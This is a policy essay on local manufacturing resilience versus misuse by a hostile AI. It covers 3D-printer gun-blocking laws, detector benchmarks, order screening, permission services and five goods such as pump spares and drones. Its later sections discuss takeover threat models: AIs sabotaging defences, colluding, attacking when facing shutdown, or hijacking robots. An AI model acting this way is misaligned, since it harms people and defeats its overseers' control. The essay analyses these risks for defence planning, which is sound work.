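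If machines shut down permanently when they lose contact with their controller, one network failure could disable every factory in the country that uses them, and local production might not survive a crisis. A hostile AI or other intruder that took over the controller could both cause the same damage deliberately and approve weapon designs for its own use.

A funder can therefore check whether each control adds a central service whose failure or capture would stop every machine. Such a service adds to *c*, the chance of a shared fault. Suppose that each year ten workshops have a 0.5% chance of a fault that stops them all. If the government adds a permission service with a 1% chance of a long outage, the chance of losing all ten roughly triples, to 1.5%.

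### Blocking software in 3D printers

Blocking software compares each design with a library of firearm parts and stops the printer from making anything too similar. New York and California passed laws in 2026 that could make this software compulsory in new printers, but neither requirement is in force yet.

New York enacted its law through the state budget, which the governor signed on 27 May (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives state agencies 90 days to convene a group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. The state must issue rules within nine months of that, and a ban on selling printers without blocking software starts a year later. If every step takes the full time, the ban will begin around the middle of 2029. If the experts decide that blocking isn't technically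 feasible, the state need not issue rules until they decide that it is.

New York's law defines a printer to include machines that cut material by following a digital file, so it appears to cover computer-controlled lathes and mills. The sales ban, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), exempts gunsmiths who hold both state and federal licences and get written approval from the attorney general. It has no exemption for a public workshop that makes pump parts.

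California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September. The Assembly had approved the final version by 60 votes to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026). The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), makes the bill's rules and sales ban depend on a standard for blocking software from ASTM International, a standards body. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published one. If a standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue rules, and the sales ban follows a year later. If the standard is in place by July 2027 and the department takes the full 24 months, the ban would start in mid-2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban may never start.

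California's new 3D printer law exempts printers that people already own, according to *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026). Legislators removed an exemption for printers sold only to aerospace, car and other industrial companies (*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law*, 2026), so the law could apply to professional workshops as well as hobbyists.

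Colorado's new law instead punishes people who knowingly print working firearms or components and places no controls on the printers, according to Thubron in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*.

Supporters of California's law include police chiefs, doctors, teachers and the city of Los Angeles. Moms Demand Action's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) cites an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. Prosecutors have also asked three printer makers to add blocking software, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026). The National Rifle Association and the digital-rights group EFF oppose the laws. The Association of 3D Printing supports them, but its chairman, Bill Decker, expects them to fail (Lieb, *‘It’s not going to work’*, 2026).

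### How well the software recognises gun parts

The software may work better than Decker suggests. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, from Columbia University, tested four methods on about 5,000 shapes new to the detectors, of which around 4,000 were weapon parts and 1,000 were harmless. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen weapon part as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless object, so guessing scores 0.5.

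| Method | Score | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing geometric features | 1.0000 | 107 milliseconds |
| AI that looks at flat images of the part | 0.9989 | 119 milliseconds |
| AI that looks at points on its surface | 0.9938 | 46 milliseconds |
| Matching exact copies of known files | 0.50 | 1 millisecond |

The geometric method missed only two weapon parts and raised no false alarms. File matching, described in the benchmark as the industry's usual method, did no better than guessing.

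A test with 1,000 harmless objects can't rule out a low rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly refused 0.3% of harmless designs would have about a 1 in 20 chance of accepting all 1,000. Lieb reports an estimate of more than three million printers worldwide. If each received one new harmless design a day, this detector would wrongly refuse about 9,000 a day. Some of these would probably be pipes, springs and tubes that people need for repairs.

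As EFF explains, a printer normally receives thousands or millions of simple movement commands rather than a shape, so software inside the printer would have to work out the shape before checking it. A printer maker could instead put the check in the program that prepares the file, but would then have to stop the printer from accepting files from any other program.

Even software that recognized every shape perfectly could not determine what a part was for. In *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), Fabbaloo asks how software could tell a gun barrel from a tube. Weinberg (2026) supports the idea of gun control and once oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, but he concludes that compulsory screening in printers would not reduce gun violence effectively. Decker expects criminals to change their designs or print elsewhere.

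Blocking is therefore most likely to stop somebody who downloads a well-known file and presses print. That may be worth doing, and Everytown presents it alongside software restrictions in schools and libraries and better moderation of online platforms. Blocking would do much less against a hostile AI that can design its own parts. The laws also cover only firearms and their parts, so a compliant printer would still make a robot bracket or a drone frame.

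Neither law requires the check to run on a remote server. But small printer makers may find it cheaper to buy checking from another company, and Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* suggests that this could lead to a fee for every print. *Daring AM* describes an early detection system developed for a cloud-based printing platform. If many makers used one such service and their machines could not print without a response from it, an outage would stop all their machines.

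### Screening customers and orders

A commercial workshop can check who is placing an order and what it is for. Companies that make DNA to order already do this. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, use software to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences, and they check that the customer is legitimate. When the software finds a match, a specialist examines the order and may ask the customer to explain it. Screening began as a voluntary practice, so the companies that did it had costs that their competitors could avoid.

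Machine shops would find it harder to screen orders than DNA suppliers do. A biologist can often tell which organism a DNA sequence came from, but a machinist may not recognise a weapon part. Aum Shinrikyo's lathe operator did not. There are also far more machine shops than DNA suppliers, and a customer refused by one shop can take the drawing to another. Screening would work best for unusual orders, such as a part with a known military use or a large batch for a company with no history.

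One advantage of screening orders over blocking software is that a person can make the final decision. Suppose that 200 workshops each receive 50 orders a week and that a simple set of warning signs flags 1% of them (invented figures). A reviewer would have 100 orders to check each week. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, so one person could do it for the whole network.

Identity checks would force an AI to find a person willing to show documents. This is a modest obstacle, given how many people have offered to work for AI agents, but the police would have a name and an address. The burden falls mostly on small and new customers, who may have no company records to show and may need a part urgently. An honest proxy with genuine papers would pass the checks, especially one who didn't know what the part was for.

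A workshop sees only its own orders, so it may not notice a customer who spreads a project among several workshops. Workshops could find such a customer by pooling their records, but anyone who broke into the shared database would see every customer's designs. Workshops should also pool their records after the work, because if they need an answer from the database before starting each job, it becomes the central service that a funder is trying to avoid. If they send weekly reports instead, they can keep making valves when the database is down, though they may discover a suspicious pattern only after delivering some of the parts.

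Websites that host design files can also screen them. ABC News' *Digital design firm agrees to block 3D guns* reports that Thingiverse, one of the largest such sites, began using software in 2025 to find and remove weapon designs, after investigators in New York found hundreds there. Printers keep working if that software fails. But people can host files elsewhere, and a capable AI could create its own designs instead of downloading them.

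### Export licences for metal printers

The US has required export licences for certain advanced metal printers since September 2024. Officials normally approve exports to close allies, including Japan, South Korea and many EU countries, and normally refuse exports to China and Russia. Licences suit machines like these because the machines are expensive, few companies make them, and a printer weighing several tonnes is hard to ship unnoticed.

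The US export controls on advanced metal 3D printing are aimed at hostile governments, and they would catch a large foreign purchase better than a hostile AI's order. An AI could have parts made on printers already in the US, or on Chinese ones. Stevenson notes in *US Imposes New Export Controls on Advanced Metal 3D Printing Technologies* that the rules don't directly affect foreign makers unless their own governments copy them.

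American manufacturers need a licence to export even to permitted destinations. Stevenson considers the extra paperwork worthwhile. An allied country that wanted twenty printers during an emergency might disagree, particularly if demand exceeded supply. Such a country should apply for licences and buy the machines before an emergency.

If the licensing office closed, new machines would arrive late but installed ones would keep running. A lock inside the machine is riskier because it can stop an installed machine. Some makers of high-end machine tools fit a sensor that disables the tool if somebody moves it, and the owner needs the maker's help to restart it. That makes smuggling harder, but it could also stop a company from moving its machines out of a danger zone, as German aircraft makers did. A funder should ask about such locks before buying and make sure somebody in the country can release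 them.

### Tracking scarce components

A government might track components such as precision reducers, the gear units in a robot's joints, because their supply would limit how quickly anyone could build many robots. Reducer makers could report every large sale, with the buyer's name and the intended use. This would burden a limited number of manufacturers and industrial buyers, but not town workshops.

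Such a register could detect orders too small to notice in production totals. Building 1,000 simple humanoids would take 10,000 main reducers, only 0.2% of a year's world output. A rule that makers report any sale of 500 or more would catch an order of reducers for just 50 robots, if the buyer placed it all at once. Most reports would concern ordinary factories that make robotic arms, so officials would still have to check whether a new buyer had a real business.

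A register would do little to stop someone who bought finished robots, and it would have large gaps unless Chinese manufacturers took part. It would be more useful for warning governments than for preventing purchases, because a sudden series of orders from unknown companies would give them some reason to investigate months before the robots were ready.

Officials can keep such a register without delaying any sale. If the register's computer fails, makers can go on shipping and report later. Officials should keep the register offline, like a supply-chain map.

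### Making owners liable for hijacked machines

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes making people legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Lawmakers have mostly considered liability for the users, providers and developers of AI. Buterin thinks users can best control how an AI behaves, but some are anonymous or too poor to pay damages. Owners of important equipment are more likely to be able to pay, and liability would give all of them a reason to secure their equipment.

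Liability would work well as an incentive for a company with a thousand warehouse robots, which could lose a great deal and can afford a security team, but it would be weak for a small workshop. Suppose a workshop with $200,000 in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI using its machines to cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the owner can't lose more than the workshop is worth, so the owner's expected loss is only $20 a year. Liability alone wouldn't persuade that owner to spend even $500 on security.

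Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer with $1 billion at stake would charge careless workshops more or refuse to cover them. But insurers might require every workshop to install the same monitoring software, which would give the workshops another weakness in common. Some owners would also give up emergency production rather than pay the premium. A government could pay the premiums of workshops that pass a security inspection, or cover losses above a fixed amount.

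The proposal has two gaps. If an intruder got into robots through their maker's faulty update, the owner would be liable and the maker might not be, unless the law or a contract passed the cost back. The proposal also wouldn't cover a machinist who filled a deceptive order, because the machinist would still control the lathe and no AI would have taken it over. Liability depends on working courts, although the fear of a lawsuit can improve security before anything goes wrong. Liability requires no permission service, so a funder can support it without making the workshops more likely to fail together.

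### Online and offline permission

Buterin's essay also describes an unusually strict online check for industrial AI chips, not for workshops. Each chip would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could authorise one owner and shut out another. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous.

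For that purpose, the service needs to be able to stop every machine, but that would make it a bad model for workshops that make chlorine valves. If each of the three bodies had a 1% chance a year of failing to sign on time (an invented figure), the machines would have almost a 3% chance a year of stopping, and any one of the bodies could also stop them deliberately.

An offline check puts the decision inside the machine. The machine can hold a public key for checking signatures, or a detector for blocking particular shapes, and needs no network connection for either. The two approaches fail in different circumstances:

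| Event | Online permission | Offline check |
|---|---|---|
| The network or server fails | Every machine waits | Machines keep working |
| An attacker captures the service | The attacker can stop every machine or approve its own designs | The attacker must get an update onto each machine |
| Officials identify a new dangerous design | They can block it the same day | Machines accept it until someone installs an update |
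| An owner tampers with the machine | The service may notice | Nobody may notice |
| A thief copies the signing key | Officials replace it once | Somebody must replace it on every machine |

A funder could combine them by giving each machine a permit that lasts six months. The machine would renew its permit whenever it had a connection and would keep working through outages shorter than that. But a stolen machine could run for up to six months after officials cancelled its permit. For a workshop that supplies waterworks, the protection is probably worth that risk. For a rare machine that could make parts for advanced weapons, a permit lasting a few weeks might be better.

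Offline blocking looks practical for desktop printers. The geometric detector took about a tenth of a second per file. On a printer's processor a hundred times slower, the check would take about 11 seconds, which is negligible for a three-hour print. All3DP warns that compulsory blocking would end offline use, but lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the check to work without a connection. New York's experts and ASTM have yet to settle the standards, so there is still time to ask for this requirement.

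An offline detector has to store its reference data on every machine. New York plans a library of firearm designs and must protect it from unauthorised access. Copying the files to every printer would defeat that protection. Printer makers could instead store only mathematical descriptions of the parts, if a laboratory first confirmed that nobody could reconstruct a weapon from the descriptions.

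### Why cheap printers are harder to control

A rule that covers only new printers leaves millions of existing ones in use. If sales of printers without blocking software were banned and owners replaced a fifth of the remaining old printers each year, about half of the printers in use would still lack the software after three years (0.8³ = 0.51). Anyone who wanted a printer without it could buy one second-hand, and EFF points out that people can build their own from widely available equipment.

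The cost of a control relative to the machine's price also matters. A thorough check on a buyer that costs $2,000 adds 0.4% to the price of a $500,000 metal printer but makes a $300 desktop printer nearly eight times as expensive. The metal printer's maker probably knows most of its customers already, because it installs and services the machines. Few people have a spare metal printer to sell, and an intruder who needs one can't easily use something else.

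Controls are more likely to work on machines and components that have few makers and poor substitutes. These controls also reduce resilience less, since most towns would never own such a machine. But the scarcest machines are often the ones a planner most wants at a second site. A delay in licensing one metal printer may do more damage than delays in licensing a hundred desktop printers, if the metal printer is the only one that can make a ship's seal housing.

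### Privacy, speech and repair

EFF's Rory Mir told Lieb that sending print files to a cloud service for checking could expose people's art and business secrets. Checking files offline would remove most of that risk, because they would never leave the building. Mir also objected that aggressive filters block lawful designs, and offline checks would still have this problem. A workshop therefore needs a quick way to appeal, or a qualified person on site who can overrule the software and record the reason.

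There is also a constitutional dispute in the US, where the National Rifle Association says Americans have a right to make firearms. *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, a law-review article, discusses whether a design file is more like protected speech or a gun part. According to the article, VanDerStok, a recent case about gun kits, did not address this question. If a court strikes down the New York law, a funder who relied on it would need another safeguard.

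Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* makes a broader objection: "We prosecute people who make illegal things, not people who own tools." This is close to Colorado's approach. Supporters of blocking answer that a person can print a gun at home without a background check, and that the police may learn about it only after a shooting. Punishment is also weaker against a hostile AI, because it can deter a proxy who knows what the parts are for, but not the AI itself or a proxy who believes the parts are for a pump.

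The repair objection is the hardest to answer. Critics cited by Thubron fear that owners would have to use manufacturer-approved software and lose open-source firmware such as Marlin. Workshops need to be able to fix their machines after a maker goes out of business or an embargo cuts off its support. But if owners can replace all of a printer's software, they can also remove the blocking software, so no technical standard can fully satisfy both sides.

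Legislators can reduce the conflict by making the offence depend on intent. An earlier draft of California's bill, also in CalMatters' record, would have made it a crime to disable blocking software in order to manufacture firearms. It would not have punished someone who replaced the firmware to repair a printer. Legislators dropped the offence from the final version, but New York's experts could recommend something similar, along with an exemption for public workshops that record their jobs and require two staff members to approve any design that a laboratory hasn't signed. Requiring a second approval would slow urgent repairs a little, but a hostile AI would have to deceive or recruit two people at each workshop instead of one.

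## Weighing the gain against the risk, good by good

No set of controls can make a workshop useless to a hostile AI, so a funder still has to judge whether a new site would do more good than harm. People disagree about this mainly because they disagree about how powerful the AI would be and who would control everyone else's equipment.

### Whether local production could deter an AI

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) makes the most hopeful case. It answers a forecast, written as a story, in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that in the story only the AI seems to benefit from better technology, even though people have cured cancer by then. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing and isolation threefold, and a simple immune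 boost by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

The filters, lamps and tests have to be manufactured. In a passage he labels science fiction, Buterin suggests that new manufacturing techniques will let people make far more of their defences locally, "without the need for global supply chains".

He expects such a war to be extremely dangerous even with these defences, but he hopes that an AI in a powerful position would not risk that position on an attack that was likely to fail at least partly. As an invented example, suppose an AI values control of the world at 100, its present position at 60 and failure at zero. Attacking makes sense only if its chance of success is above 60%, so defences that cut the chance from 95% to 50% would deter it. But an AI that expects its developers to shut it down next month might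 value its present position at only 5, and it would still attack with a 50% chance of success.

A more sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, argues that people overstate how easily innovation alone can give defenders the advantage, and that spreading "defensive" technology is unlikely to deter much.

Buterin's arguments depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public debate so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He calls his arguments speculative and warns against treating them as near-certainties.

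### Who would control the defenders' machines

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) defends the forecast, which he co-wrote. He agrees that preparation could prevent a sudden knockout blow, but he thinks the AI would still win the war. Even if France had a power grid that resisted hacking, for example, it would have to defeat an army of robots and drones that the AI had built in the US and China, the world's two largest economies.

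The AI might also have designed the defenders' equipment. Kokotajlo imagines that, in the forecast, the leading AI companies absorb or crush their rivals, and their AIs develop nearly all new technology. He expects those AIs to sabotage anything that could stop them. A commenter adds that they could fail to invent a crucial defence, or deliver a poor version of it.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, replies that people could test for this by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts for their own 50, and becoming suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would agree on what a missing idea meant. He also fears that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month delay matters little because installing equipment across a country takes years.

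Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, warns that having several AI companies may not help, because several misaligned AIs could conspire against people and share the gains. Davidson answers that any one of them could betray the others for a reward from humans. Finnveden thinks people are unlikely to offer a large enough reward.

The sabotage objection is much weaker for machines that people have already designed and tested. An AI in 2030 can't weaken a lathe that a workshop bought in 2026 and never connected to the internet, although it could tamper with replacement parts. Kokotajlo's point about production is harder to answer, since a few workshops can't outproduce the two largest economies. But workshops can keep water running during an embargo, or during a cyberattack by a much weaker AI, and a funder should value them mainly for that and treat deterrence as a bonus.

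Timing also affects the choice. In *d/acc*, the objection Buterin found most compelling was that strong AI might arrive within three years and superintelligence three years later, too soon for defensive technology alone to protect people. A funder who finds this plausible should begin with measures that take months, such as disconnecting machines and stockpiling goods, before paying for a factory that will open in five years.

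### Producing at home while restricting dangerous technology

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments have advanced AI chips made at home and secure the supply of drones, while also keeping AI chips and dangerous AI models from terrorists and small hostile states.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that many people should have a technology if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider the choice debatable when a technology favours attackers but can do only local harm.

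They want chip factories at home because the world depends on Taiwan for the best AI chips. They write that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade at 10% or more. They would use subsidies to cover the higher cost of domestic factories.

Buterin would rather not rely on central authorities, because he thinks the danger often comes from them. Both sides could support a workshop for pump parts, but the disagreement matters a great deal for machines that could make vaccines.

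The rule is also hard to apply to a general-purpose machine such as a lathe, which is equally useful for protection and misuse. A funder has to consider what a particular site will make and who else could already make it.

### Why a fourth site is harder to justify than a second

Users lose their whole supply only if every site fails, but an attacker may need just one site that will fill a harmful order. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of being open to misuse, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* sites is open is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so adding a fourth site to three raises it from 2.97% to 3.94%. In the earlier example, where a shared fault had a 2% chance of stopping every workshop, adding the fourth site cut the chance of total supply loss only from 2.10% to 2.01%.

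The two changes cannot be compared directly, because one misused site and a total loss of supply do different amounts of harm. The last column of this table shows how bad a total loss would have to be, relative to having one or more sites open to misuse, for the extra site to be worthwhile.

| Site added | Fall in chance of losing all supply | Rise in chance that at least one site is open | Total loss must be at least |
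|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 8.82 percentage points | 0.99 points | 0.11 times as bad |
| Third | 0.88 points | 0.98 points | 1.1 times as bad |
| Fourth | 0.09 points | 0.97 points | 11 times as bad |

Each extra site makes the test about ten times harder to pass. A fourth site could still pass it for chlorine valves, because months without safe water could kill thousands of people, while a misused workshop might make a few crude guns.

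A smaller site can also do less harm. The example assumes that each workshop could supply the whole country. If a government instead divided one plant's capacity among four sites, there would be four times as many chances of misuse, but each site could make only a quarter as many parts, so the expected number of misused parts would stay the same. Dividing capacity doesn't help when a small quantity is enough to do harm, as with a single gun barrel.

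The sites may not be independent either. If one stolen password opened them all, adding sites would not make a break-in more likely, but each break-in would give the intruder more machines.

### What an attacker could already buy or seize

The table also leaves out any other machines an attacker could use. Suppose the region already has 500 commercial machine shops, each with the same 1% chance of being open to misuse. The chance that at least one is open to misuse is then 99.3%, and another workshop would raise it by less than 0.01 percentage points. In that case, the fourth public workshop would be worthwhile even if a total loss of supply were only about 7% as bad as misuse.

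A capable AI may have plenty of money to spend in those shops. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and they expect an advanced AI could do the same. A new source of something already on open sale therefore gives an attacker little extra help, unless the attacker needs so much of it that existing sellers would become suspicious.

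In open conflict the AI wouldn't need to hide and might seize whole factories. The uplift from a new site would then depend on how much it added to the total the AI could seize. For example, a company like the one in western Ukraine makes 52,000 drones a year, only about 0.05% of the 100 million that Denain and Rivière consider achievable worldwide by the end of 2030.

Nobody has measured the uplift from local production of any of the five goods below, so the verdicts are judgements.

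### Water-pump spares: fund a few workshops

Local workshops can offer waterworks a large gain, because the failure of a cheap seal housing or rotor can stop a pump that otherwise works. Where commercial machine shops already exist, local workshops add almost nothing to the risk of misuse. The best alternative is to store spares, which waterworks should do anyway for parts that workshops can't make, such as the flat rings in a seal.

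Once there are three workshops, a government should spend the money on reducing shared faults, which in the earlier example protected supply far better than adding sites did. Keeping machines offline would help with this and also make them harder to hijack.

The controls can be light. Job records, customer checks and a second approval for unsigned designs should be enough, and none of them needs an online permission service.

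Spare parts won't protect a waterworks against every attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack in which false sensor readings let contaminated water through while the pumps keep running. Staff who test the water by hand would be more useful against that than spare parts.

The verdict would change if a workshop wanted the region's first large metal printer, because it would give a hostile AI's proxies a service they could not get elsewhere. It would also change if the workshop were in a town that an armed group might capture.

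### Medical consumables: store them first, then print

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend stockpiling protective equipment, which makes it available on the first day of an emergency. Printing is most useful for items that nobody thought to store, or that run out before a factory has its moulds ready. In 2020 these included face shields and test swabs. Hospitals can limit the cost of a stockpile by using the oldest items first and replacing them.

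Printing medical parts locally would give a hostile AI negligible help, since anyone can buy a desktop printer for a few hundred dollars. Controls should therefore protect patients by requiring approved designs, and leak tests for parts that carry air. Workshops can't fill sterile bags with intravenous fluid, so a country needs a second plant or a foreign supplier for those.

Making vaccines locally would change the balance of gain and risk. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin suggested that every village could have a "bio printer" to make nasal vaccines. He wants the same independence for food and electricity because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from disrupted supply chains.

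A machine that could make any vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen, depending on what it could build. Hendrycks and colleagues place biology among the fields that favour attackers, because developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen. Keeping each site small offers little protection, since a pathogen copies itself after release. If 1,000 villages each had a machine with an independent 0.1% chance of being open to misuse, the chance that at least one was open would be about 63%.

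A few licensed laboratories that screen every order would be safer than a machine in every village. Village machines might become acceptable if engineers could build them to make only a narrow range of harmless products and to be very hard to modify.

### Power transformers: buy spares and consider a second large plant

An attack could cause a sudden shortage of large transformers, which small workshops can't make. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that someone who hijacked digital thermostats could cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

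Suppose an attack destroys 20 transformers in a country whose only plant makes 10 a year. Even if the plant drops all other orders, replacing them all takes two years. With eight spares, the plant has to build only 12, which takes about 14 months. A second plant of the same size would cut that to about seven months.

Spares are the best alternative to a new plant and should come first, but they take about two years to arrive, so a government has to order them well before it needs them. Better security for thermostats would help prevent the damage.

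Making transformers locally would give a hostile AI little extra help. The AI would need transformers to power more data centres, but most buyers are electricity companies or large industrial firms, and a maker can check an unknown customer before starting work. The main controls are ordinary security for the plant's computers and an offline record of where the spare transformers are.

A second transformer plant would lose most of its value if it bought steel from the same mill as the first, or if data centres reserved all its output. A government that subsidises the plant should therefore require it to supply damaged substations first. If the usual wait for a transformer fell to a few months, spares would probably be enough without a second plant.

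### Drones: only for a country that expects an attack

A country facing invasion could gain a great deal from producing more drones. Hendrycks and colleagues consider large-scale production almost unavoidable for states preparing for future wars, and they warn that many states depend on Chinese components. Assembly is already easy to spread, so a government should reduce this dependence by paying for motors and batteries from a second country. The best short-term alternative is a stockpile of motors.

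Buterin is more cautious about weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who starts making military technology to help Ukraine may find a year later that the important war is in Gaza, and that they cannot assume the same side will stay both good and dominant. He favours technology that helps defenders, but attackers can use cheap drones too.

Another assembly workshop would help a hostile AI very little, because the AI could buy drones or pay people to assemble them in a rented room. A store of armed drones would help it much more, since explosives are harder to get. The army should keep explosives away from the drones until it needs to arm them, and require a person to fit the explosives. It should also install software updates on one batch of drones at a time, so that a hijacked update can't reach the whole stock at once.

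If the threat of invasion ended, the government could stop the subsidies and keep a reserve of parts. The risk would increase sharply if the army bought drones that could launch and choose targets without people, because an intruder would no longer need human crews.

### Robot joint components: move production before adding to it

New plants for reducers, the gear units in robot joints, would protect robot makers and factories against an embargo. But this protection is less urgent than it is for water or medicine, since most factories can postpone buying a robot. They can also keep spare reducers for the robotic arms they already use, which is the best alternative to building new plants.

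Of the five goods, reducers could give the largest uplift in a rush to build robots. The plant in the earlier example, which made both main types of reducer, would raise the present limit on humanoid production by 10%. Moving some existing production to a second country would give buyers two sources without raising the limit.

However, a hostile AI might not need many robots. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that hacks existing humanoids and uses them to make and release biological weapons. Limiting the supply of reducers would not stop that, so robot makers also need secure update systems. The most useful control on reducers is an offline register of large sales.

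Commercial growth may soon make restraint pointless, because if the world made four times as many reducers, the same plant would raise the limit by only 2.5%. An embargo on robots that hospitals or food producers needed would also strengthen the case for new production.

Kokotajlo's argument about robot armies gives another reason to build new reducer plants. If one country made nearly all the world's reducers and a hostile AI gained control of its factories, everyone else would struggle to build robots to resist it. If evidence showed that AI could run robots without human help, this danger would be more pressing, but every new plant would also be more useful to the AI. In that case, a government should build a plant only if it was confident it could keep control of it.
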